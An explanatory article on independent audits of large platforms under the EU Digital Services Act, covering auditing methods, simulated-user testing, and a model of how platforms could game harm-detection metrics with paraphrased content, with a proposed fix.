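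The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to minors and to users' wellbeing. Independent auditors must check every year whether the platforms comply. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. It covers the transparency of recommender systems, advertising based on profiles of minors, and advertising that uses sensitive personal data.

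The auditors mostly used methods from financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, interviewed managers, watched staff carry out procedures and repeated some procedures themselves. These methods can show that a company has a control and that it worked on the day of the audit. They are less suitable for a recommender, whose behaviour changes with each user and update. Solarova and colleagues found that methods differed greatly between reports and often lacked technical depth.

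A platform's own explanations of its recommendations can mislead an auditor who relies on them instead of testing the system. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors should also create simulated users and record what the recommender shows them. An account that behaves like a 14-year-old could reveal how quickly harmful videos appear, which a review of documents can't do. But simulated users can't reveal whether people lose sleep or regret the time they spend, so auditing for compulsive use would also require data on real people, such as the results of the platform's own experiments.

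### Passing an audit without reducing harm

When a regulator judges platforms by a number, the platforms have a reason to improve it in the easiest way. Burnat and Davidson (2026) analyse one such way in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*. A harmful post can exist in several versions that mean the same thing but differ in wording, captions or thumbnails, and software that detects harm may score these versions very differently. A platform can then keep recommending the same harmful message in versions that the software misses.

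In their model, the audit score is the average detector score of everything the platform recommends:

M = Σ (share of recommendations that go to version v) × (detector score of v).

Suppose a harmful post scores 0.85 in its original wording and 0.10 when paraphrased, harmless posts score 0, and a platform passes if M is at most 0.20. The table shows some possible feeds.

| Feed | Audit score | Result |
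|---|---|---|
| 60% harmful, original wording | 0.51 | Fails |
| 60% harmful, paraphrased | 0.06 | Passes |
| 100% harmful, paraphrased | 0.10 | Passes |

Burnat and Davidson fix this by grouping versions that mean the same thing and giving every version the highest score in its group. The paraphrase then also scores 0.85, so changing the wording gains nothing. The first two feeds score 0.51 and fail, and the third scores 0.85. At most 0.20/0.85 = 23.5% of a passing platform's recommendations can be harmful. With the original scoring, the same calculation gives 0.20/0.10 = 200%, which sets no limit because the share can't exceed 100% anyway.

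The remedy depends on grouping posts correctly. People may disagree about whether two posts mean the same thing, so Burnat and Davidson add a margin of error to the limit. This margin has to cover the worst case, because even if reviewers agree about 95% of versions, the platform could concentrate its recommendations on the other 5%.

The tests of the method used invented catalogues of content, so the results show that this kind of gaming is possible, not that any platform does it. The method also doesn't cover new paraphrases from outside the published groups, or a platform that influences how the regulator draws up the groups.

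Measures of compulsive use would need different protections, because a platform could game them without changing the wording of any post. If a regulator set a target for use between 1 and 5 a.m., a platform could send fewer notifications during those hours and more at midnight. If the target were the number of people who override their own time limits, the platform could make the limits harder to find, so that fewer people set them.
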